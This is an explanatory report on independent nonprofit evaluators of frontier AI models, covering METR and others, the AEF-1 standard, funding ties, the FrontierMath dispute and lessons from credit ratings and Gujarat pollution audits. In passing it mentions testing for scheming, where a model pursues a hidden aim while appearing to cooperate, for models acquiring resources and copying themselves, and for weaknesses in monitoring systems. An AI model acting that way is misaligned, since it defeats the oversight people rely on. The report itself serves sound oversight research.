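# Independent nonprofit evaluators of AI models

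## What an independent nonprofit evaluator is

An independent nonprofit evaluator is an organisation whose technical staff test advanced AI models and examine what the models' developers claim about safety. It is not part of those developers and takes no fee from them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), which studies whether the companies building the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside checks of AI companies, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

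Independent evaluators are needed because developers hold the evidence about their own models. A developer trains the model, controls access to its internal workings and data, and runs most of the tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how companies therefore largely decide what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what is made public and how it is interpreted. Outsiders have to judge the companies' claims from what the companies choose to release.

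More disclosure would help only up to a point. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply in other settings, or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. But they accept that companies have good reason to keep some safety and security details confidential, and that other details mean little to untrained readers. They propose a solution that other industries adopted long ago, in which an outside expert sees the confidential material and publishes a conclusion the public can rely on.

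### Evaluations, audits and system cards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count only models whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model can stop qualifying without changing.

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how much a model could help an attacker break into a company's network. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others test the safeguards around the model. The results can inform decisions about safeguards and release. For example, a developer that finds its model very capable in biology may make it refuse certain requests from the general public, then test it again before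 deciding whether to release it.

An evaluation produces a finding about one model in one setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Kalkar and colleagues therefore argue that a finding should cover only the version, configuration and use tested, and that a new version should bring a new review. They add that the use matters as much as the model, since the same model may draft emails or screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an outside check.

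An audit is broader than an evaluation. It assesses a developer's practices or claims against stated criteria, and it may include evaluations. Brundage and colleagues envision auditors who would examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and would interview staff. These auditors would also examine how the company uses its models internally, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. An audit is supposed to determine whether the company has followed its own safety policy, which even a well-designed capability test can't show.

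Most people who read evaluation results read them in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. System cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results, according to NPR. Some outside evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, so readers can at least compare the evaluator's account with the developer's summary of it.

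### Four kinds of assessor

Several kinds of organisation test AI models, often with similar methods. They differ in who owns them, who pays them and what the work is for.

| Assessor | Owner | Usual payer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The developer | The developer | Inform decisions on release and safeguards | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team |
| Commercial contractor | Shareholders or partners | The client, often the developer | Deliver a service for a fee | Accenture, working with Anthropic |
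| Government institute | The state | Taxpayers | Inform government | UK AI Security Institute |
| Nonprofit | Nobody; a board holds it to its stated mission | Donors and foundations, sometimes governments | Publish evidence for the public, governments and companies | METR |

The developer's own team has the best access because it sees the model first and can test it throughout training. But it also has the least freedom, since its managers also decide on the launch.

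Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, in mid-September 2026. Accenture's staff are to work as embedded evaluators, meaning they work inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its tools in other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

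Governments have also built their own evaluation teams. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the mission of the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Since November 2023, the institute has assembled one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. State ownership removes the commercial motive, but it does not by itself give evaluators access to developers' models. The institute's American counterpart relied on voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024.

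A nonprofit cannot distribute profits to owners, so its leaders don't get a share of profits from keeping clients happy. The boundary between nonprofit evaluators and government is unclear, though. METR's funders include the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office.

Whether ownership matters depends on the outsider's task. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three uses for third-party assessment in its report on the subject: confirming a developer's claims, adding independence of method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. A virologist whom the developer pays for a month can supply expertise, but a sceptical reader will want to know about the payment if the virologist is confirming the developer's claims.

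### What independence requires

Any evaluator can call itself independent. In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues tried to make this claim testable with a standard named AEF-1. Stosz is head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. METR also contributed to the standard, according to the organisation's *Careers* page. The standard is voluntary, and several evaluators had adopted it by September 2026.

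AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for a single evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises them. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model their own open-ended queries, and ideally they can also examine its internals. They need enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing, and enough time to be thorough. They also need control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and the presentation of results, and they must be transparent about their methods. The standard adds a list of questions about the circumstances of the evaluation and about conflicts of interest.

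SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, answered those questions for its work on OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to an evaluation period of five business days. AEF-1 puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then, by its own account, received four business days. The standard gave outsiders a figure to compare this with and required SecureBio to report the shortfall in writing, but it did not get SecureBio more time.

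As Adan and colleagues summarize them, the four conditions also don't limit how much equity an evaluator or its staff may hold in the developer, or how much of the evaluator's income may come from the developer. The questions on conflicts of interest cover these ties, but on this description an evaluator only has to disclose them, not end them. An evaluator with a large shareholding in the developer could therefore answer every question honestly and still be a poor choice.

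Individual organisations have written firmer rules for themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the London evaluator to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, and to refusing work whose payment depends on the result. METR turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would impose some rules of this kind on everyone: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between the industry and audit work in either direction.

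Adan and colleagues object that a standard for single evaluations presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access to be worth assessing. Their own definition requires that the evaluator be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep operating from one model release to the next. AEF-1's conditions cover these abilities only for the length of one evaluation. They also extend the list of parties whose influence counts beyond the developer to whoever supplies the computing power, data, funding and model access.

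Their evidence comes from twelve African evaluation projects between 2022 and 2025, for which they coded separately who designed the evaluation and who controlled the resources it ran on. None of the projects that controlled the design but not the resources achieved more than partial independence. They found a similar division in the joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and no document shows Kenya running a model. The sample is small and coded from published documents, and the authors acknowledge that the Kenyan record does not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the work alone. Still, an evaluator can be free of the developer and depend just as heavily on somebody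 else, which the usual worry about developers' money overlooks.

### Three borderline cases

A charity may use a developer's models free of charge, as METR does. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers bill for model use). In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". AEF-1 allows this arrangement if METR controls its methods, which it says it does, and discloses the tie, which it has done.

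Adan and colleagues would rate it lower, because they treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, but a provider's credits as only partly so, since the provider can withdraw them. How much this matters seems to depend on what the evaluator would lose. A donor could pay for tokens if a provider stopped giving free use of a public model, but no donor can buy early access to an unreleased model, which has no substitute. Dependence on early access is therefore more serious, although it doesn't appear in the evaluator's accounts.

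A university laboratory with a grant from the company whose models it tests is in some ways better placed. If the company has committed to three years of funding and cannot take the money back, the laboratory controls its resources for that time much as it would with a foundation's grant. The problem arises when the grant is due for renewal. Adan and colleagues draw here on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even though nobody censors them. Under AEF-1, the laboratory would have to declare the grant but could continue testing the company's models.

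Apollo Research's rules would forbid it. Apollo generally charges those it works for a fair market fee, but refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This policy makes sense even though a fee looks more like being bought than a grant does. The parties can fix a fee in advance for a defined piece of work, whatever the result. A general grant has no end point and depends on goodwill, so the evaluator's gratitude cannot be separated from its findings. It seems fair to trust the laboratory's first study more than its fifth, and to ask how much of its budget the company covers.

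The last case is a company that a regulator pays. Public payment could remove the evaluator's financial tie to the companies it assesses. The closest real example is from February 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce without regulatory powers, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI. The institute and Scale were to develop the criteria jointly, and participating companies would test their models once and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing infrastructure. FedScoop did not report who would pay for the testing.

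Even if the government had paid for all of it, the arrangement would have had two weaknesses. The companies being assessed decided whether the government saw the results, which is hard to reconcile with any requirement of transparency. Scale also made its money in the industry it was to judge, and Meta, a developer of frontier models, took a large minority stake in Scale in June 2025, four months after the announcement. Public funding removes one conflict of interest but not those created by an evaluator's owners and other customers.

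### How the field began

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project led by Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit in California. Its staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release, looking for signs that a model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In December 2023 the project separated from the Alignment Research Center and became METR. It is still a nonprofit, and has since run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For most of its history it measured what agents can do. More recently it has also studied whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions.

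Epoch AI started in 2022 as a nonprofit research institute and studied trends in AI, such as how fast computing power, data and benchmark scores grow, before moving into evaluation. SecureBio moved into evaluation from biosecurity. Transluce, which opened in 2024, builds tools for examining how models behave. NPR described both SecureBio and Transluce as nonprofits in September 2026.

Apollo Research is no longer a nonprofit evaluator, so lists that still count it as one are out of date. It began in mid-2023, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), and became known for testing for scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. In its first years it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends its legal status to a project. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit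 company with a public purpose written into its charter, citing growing market demand for its research and evaluations. It set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents, and announced new governance rules meant to hold the company to its mission. It may well go on doing the same work to the same standard.

Not every nonprofit in the field tests models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has charitable status in the United States and describes itself as a think tank. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to work out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Legal form is also separate from any official licence. Several American states have begun to create schemes that may designate independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, and Kalkar and colleagues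 expect the applicants to range from established firms to individual consultants.

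## Who pays the evaluators today, and which ties remain

Developers themselves do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), maps all 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public system cards. Of these, 68% were internal. Outsiders did the rest, about 166, or slightly more than two per system card.

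The researchers traced each evaluation to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. They found few outside evaluators, and the same ones recur across developers. Some take money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from the same small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

In so small a field, some funders would appear repeatedly by chance. The researchers therefore compared the real network with what chance alone would produce, and found the real funding significantly more concentrated. Chance can't be the whole explanation, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks look for organisations that test for them, and they have few to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues saw only "a small number of specialized private evaluators", and gave METR, Apollo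 Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples. Donors would fund the same few evaluators even if no donor wanted to influence the results.

The 68% figure counts a quick benchmark run the same as weeks of expert testing, so it doesn't measure how much the outside work mattered. It also excludes reports that an evaluator publishes on its own website and that no system card cites.

A bigger limitation is that the network shows only what evaluators and funders disclose. American charities must publish their tax returns, but most are allowed to withhold their donors' names, and the returns come out long after the money arrives. Gifts made through a pooled fund or donation platform can appear under the intermediary's name. Evaluators also keep some of this information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, in a policy that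 covers funding and relationships with developers as well as unreleased models. The missing information could include developers' money or more overlap between donors, but it could also include small independent donors, which would make the field less concentrated than it looks.

### OpenAI's money behind FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over funding from a developer involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and a specialist may need hours or days to solve one. Epoch kept them private so that models could not learn the answers in training. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them.

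On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed its o3 model and said that it had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, a web forum, that many of the mathematicians had contributed without knowing about OpenAI's involvement.

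Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could read them and most of the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that its contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

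Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI broke it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Epoch was still preparing problems for that test that OpenAI had not seen. But even without training on the questions, a developer that can read them can see what kind of mathematics its model is missing and choose the version and settings that do best on them.

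Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. This does not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the preview, OpenAI had probably let its model compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the undisclosed contract still gave readers reason to suspect cheating.

Epoch apologised and promised to tell future contributors who was funding a project and who would see their work. It did not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. When it released a harder set called Tier 4 in July 2025, again with OpenAI's funding, it gave OpenAI no access to 20 of the 48 private problems. A model that does much better on the 28 problems OpenAI can see than on the other 20 may have been trained on those 28.

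With so few problems, the check can detect only large differences. If a model solves about half the problems, its scores on the two groups would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch kept taking the developer's money but changed the terms on disclosure and access. This may be enough for a benchmark, since anyone can compare the scores. It would work less well for an evaluator that has to judge whether a company's safety argument is convincing, because there are no held-out answers to check that judgement against.

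### How METR pays its way

METR avoids this problem by refusing developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, and says in *Why donate?* that having a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. The foundations it names include the Sijbrandij Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. It has also received money from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Governments contribute too, through the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office's contract for advice on assessing loss-of-control risks.

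The donor list gives no amounts, but two announcements give some idea of their size. In October 2024, the Audacious Project, a funding collective housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* lists several members of the collective, including the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, but doesn't identify which of them paid for Canary.

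In the second announcement, on 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. It plans to spend this on risk assessments, incident investigations and evaluations of the systems that monitor AI agents, among other things. The commitments may cover several years, and METR may not raise as much in the next six months, so its annual budget cannot be calculated from the $71 million. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* nevertheless doubled the figure to $142 million a year and called it a large budget.

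METR needs this much partly because the researchers it hires are expensive. In an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR said that it competes with developers for researchers, whose soaring pay limits how fast it can grow. On its *Careers* page, it promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. An evaluator that pays such salaries without charging developers needs very large donations, and few donors can make them.

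The same appeal contained a looser donation rule than today's. METR was then open to gifts from developers' employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Today's ban also covers gifts that an employee only directs, such as those made through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the giver recommends grants. The ban rules out a potentially large source of funding, since Anthropic's employees have pledged large amounts of their shares to charity. At least as worded, it does not cover former employees who still own shares.

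### What happens when the largest donor leaves

The number of donors an evaluator has is a poor measure of its dependence on them. For example, a hypothetical evaluator with four donors might spend $10 million a year and hold $2 million in reserve.

| Donor | Share of income | Amount | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $5.0 million | 0.2500 |
| B | 25% | $2.5 million | 0.0625 |
| C | 15% | $1.5 million | 0.0225 |
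| D | 10% | $1.0 million | 0.0100 |
| Total | 100% | $10.0 million | 0.3450 |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of income. It equals 1 with a single donor and 0.25 with four equal donors. The evaluator's index is 0.345, so its income is about as concentrated as if it came from three equal donors (1 divided by 0.345 is 2.9).

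Suppose that donor D leaves just before the year begins. The evaluator loses $1 million and covers it from the reserve. If A leaves instead, income falls to $5 million, and the evaluator has $7 million including the reserve, against a planned budget of $10 million. If it spends as planned, the money runs out in mid-September. To avoid this, the director can cut spending by 30% immediately. If she instead looks for a new donor until the end of June and doesn't find one, she will have spent $5 million and will have to cut spending in the second half of the year by 60%. Since most of the budget is salaries, either cut means losing staff whom a developer would quickly hire.

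The loss also makes the evaluator more dependent on its remaining funders. B now supplies half of what is left, and the index rises to 0.38. A can have influence without threatening anyone, because the director can work out these effects herself and may hesitate to start a project that A would dislike.

### Free use of the developers' models

A ban on payments from AI companies doesn't rule out support in kind. METR acknowledged early on that companies gave it computing credits and access that the public did not have. Today it also uses free tokens for research and engineering unrelated to evaluating a particular company's model.

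Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accepting free tokens undermines METR's refusal of cash, because tokens are the developers' main product and METR's are worth millions of dollars. He gives no calculation for the figure, and he accepts that METR would never resell the tokens, so they cannot pay salaries. But free tokens still save money that METR would otherwise have to raise. If the invented evaluator received $2 million of tokens on top of its $10 million in cash, developers would be supplying a sixth of its resources, and none of this would appear in the table of donors. Evaluators could settle much of the argument by publishing the value, at list price, of the tokens they use from each developer.

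Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is difficult to reconcile with current practice. As far as anyone has shown, METR holds no equity in Anthropic. Operational dependence is harder to avoid for an evaluator that works inside the company, since Anthropic supplies the models, the documents and the permission to be there. In the same update, Anthropic counts Accenture, its business partner, among its evaluators.

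### Donors who own shares in developers

Some funders of AI safety work were early investors in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Tallinn, and it lists Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, as a donor. The announcement doesn't show what stake, if any, Tallinn or Schmidt holds in Anthropic today, and neither has to publish it.

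More is known about Moskovitz's stake, mostly through Forbes. According to Protos, Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes estimated the holding at $500 million that November, and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion. The tax return of the couple's Good Ventures Foundation doesn't narrow this down, because it groups private holdings into broad categories and doesn't name Anthropic. Moskovitz has confirmed the shares but not their value, and replied to critics that they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit".

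The critics' case depends on whether money from these shares reaches METR. In September 2026, newsletter writer Kevin Bass claimed in a widely read post that Moskovitz's stake helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and that both support METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its donors, though its list ends with "many others".

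Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges writes that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. If this money is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total. Gyges suspects that everyone understood from the start where the money would end up, but admits that he cannot prove it. Even without such an understanding, anyone who checked only the grant's direct source would see RAND, not Coefficient Giving.

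Moskovitz's reply addresses personal enrichment but not the foundation's interest. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares can give away more if Anthropic does well. Several donors with such holdings would also be less independent of one another than they look. If donors A and C in the invented example both held most of their wealth in one developer's shares, a fall in the price could cost the evaluator 65% of its income at once. Counting them as a single donor raises the index from 0.345 to 0.495, about the same as for two equal donors.

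Tracing grants will not show whether any of this has affected METR's findings. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic would want gentle reports on Anthropic and harsh ones on its competitors. METR has published reports of new vulnerabilities in the internal monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not fit that pattern, although two reports are limited evidence. A better test would compare METR's conclusions about Anthropic's models with those of evaluators who have different donors, but such comparisons are hard to find because there is little outside evaluation, as the ICML mapping shows.

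### Colleagues, friends and shared beliefs

METR's staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR defends this kind of hiring on grounds of competence. Developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model, and people who have done such work are better at finding the weak points. This is a convincing reason to hire them, but it doesn't explain why a particular person should review a former employer.

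METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for financial auditors, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would have to step aside. He thinks METR would probably have to do the same under such rules. METR's wider circle of supporters also has ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

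METR reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. This disclosure is honest, and critics have drawn some of their best material from it. But a reader who learns that "some staff" have friends at a company can't tell whether those staff wrote the report. Apollo Research keeps people with a financial interest out of the evaluation concerned. That rule would be easy to extend to close personal relationships, but in a field this small, it might leave too few people to do the evaluation.

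The most prominent critic is David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed METR as an embedded evaluator in September 2026, Sacks disputed that METR was fully independent, citing its ties to staff and investors connected with Anthropic. Others accused METR and Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hurt competitors and open-source projects. Infobae found no evidence that METR acts on Anthropic's instructions or that the two have a coordinated plan. This is a good response to the accusation of coordination but only a partial response to Sacks, because people who share friends and investors with a company may go easy on it without being told to.

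Sacks has his own dispute with Anthropic. He had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's opposition to regulation is a reason to check his claims about METR, but most of the ties he points to are on the public record, and they matter just as much whoever lists them.

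Shared beliefs are harder to deal with than shared funding. Several of METR's main donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has spent large sums on AI risk research. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI systems. If evaluators, their donors and many developers' safety staff share this outlook, the field may study some dangers in great detail and largely neglect others. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation is open to "industry and ideological capture" because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies and has few governing institutions. They want lawmakers to decide which risks require outside evaluation, leaving evaluators only to apply the criteria, and they want evaluations to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. They work for evaluation organisations and may have an interest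 in a wider remit, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

Specialists can reply that choosing a subject is different from choosing the results. An oncologist is not biased for studying cancer, and donors with other worries can fund other tests. METR's results lend this reply some support. METR found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, which suits people who expect rapid and dangerous progress. But it also ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which suits those people much less. Published results are still a poor way to detect a monoculture, because it would show more in the studies that nobody proposes.

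## Ways to fund evaluators without letting developers choose them

An evaluator that charged developers for its work would not need wealthy donors. Most industries pay their auditors this way. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the party being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The best-documented failure of issuer-pays involves credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts.

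### How issuer-pays went wrong before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold claims on the repayments as securities. Banks needed good ratings to sell these securities widely, because rules bar some investors, such as pension funds, from holding low-rated debt. A bank issuing securities could choose among three main agencies: Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Issuers often let agencies preview the loans and asked for preliminary ratings, according to a former Moody's director quoted in WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) explains that an issuer that disliked a rating could pay a small fee to keep it confidential. Investors therefore saw only the ratings issuers chose to publish.

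The same banks kept bringing new deals, so a strict rating agency risked losing far more than one fee. Moody's and S&P each rated about 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007. The three agencies' combined annual revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007 to more than $6 billion. These figures come from *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), which summarizes a Senate inquiry into the agencies.

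Analysts could face pressure to be lenient without being ordered to. In one email from the inquiry, a Merrill Lynch banker agreed to a fee on the assumption that Moody's would look for "some middle ground with respect to the ratings". Moody's replied that its analysis did not depend on fees. An S&P analyst complained of having to "massage" the figures for risky mortgages "to preserve market share". Agencies sometimes took analysts off deals after the analysts resisted a banker's demands. By April 2010, more than 90% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007 with the top rating, AAA, had been downgraded to junk.

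Statistical evidence is more useful than emails from an inquiry, which can pick the worst ones. Efing and Hau examined 1,501 cases of an agency rating a European deal. After controlling for the quality of the underlying loans, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This favouritism was twice as large for the riskiest tenth of deals, and it was statistically detectable only during the credit boom of 2004 to 2006. A good record under issuer-pays in quiet years is therefore weak evidence of how an assessor will behave in a boom.

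S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers allows a cleaner comparison, because it came in 1974, four years after Moody's made the same switch. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to the same level once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those with high expected fees or low credit quality.

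Higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, perhaps because they had better information. Shopping for ratings also can't explain the whole collapse of 2007. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) finds that securities with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as we would expect if issuers had shopped for ratings, but more than 80% of securities had ratings from two or three agencies. Levin also blames rating models built on little data about the new kinds of mortgage. There is strong evidence that issuer-pays encouraged leniency, but it is less clear how much of the collapse issuer-pays caused.

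Legal requirements for ratings also protected lenient agencies from losing customers. John Coffee (2008), a law professor, told the Senate that agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". Investors could not buy without a rating, so issuers would have kept paying for one even if everyone knew it was inflated. The same could happen in AI if a law required developers to hire an auditor but let them choose which one.

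Congress considered radical reform of credit rating agencies while drafting the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but passed the act without it (Insurance Journal, 2011). Taking the choice of agency away from issuers might not have been enough. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them accurate. A guaranteed income may remove an assessor's reason to work hard along with its reason to lie.

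### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy for both problems. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its licence.

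These safeguards did not work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the incentives (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old system.

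The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
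- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

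Pollution also fell at factories under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on a common scale. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Accurate reports put these factories at the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

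Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They introduced the first three changes together, so they could not say which mattered most. But reporting improved suddenly when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had a separate effect. They also warned that the gains might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

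### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that changing who pays is only part of the remedy. An AI evaluator could also receive its assignments from a third party, earn enough to do the work properly and expect someone to repeat some of its tests. Gujarat's experience also gives reason to doubt that rotation alone would keep evaluators honest, since the old system already had a three-year limit.

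Backchecks would be harder in AI than in pollution auditing, where two laboratories can sample the same waste pipe a few days apart and expect similar results. A second evaluator can rerun a test of a model's hacking ability if the developer keeps the same version available, although results vary from run to run. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, and no measurement can settle the disagreement. Evaluators who were paid for agreeing with a second opinion might learn to write what most of their colleagues think.

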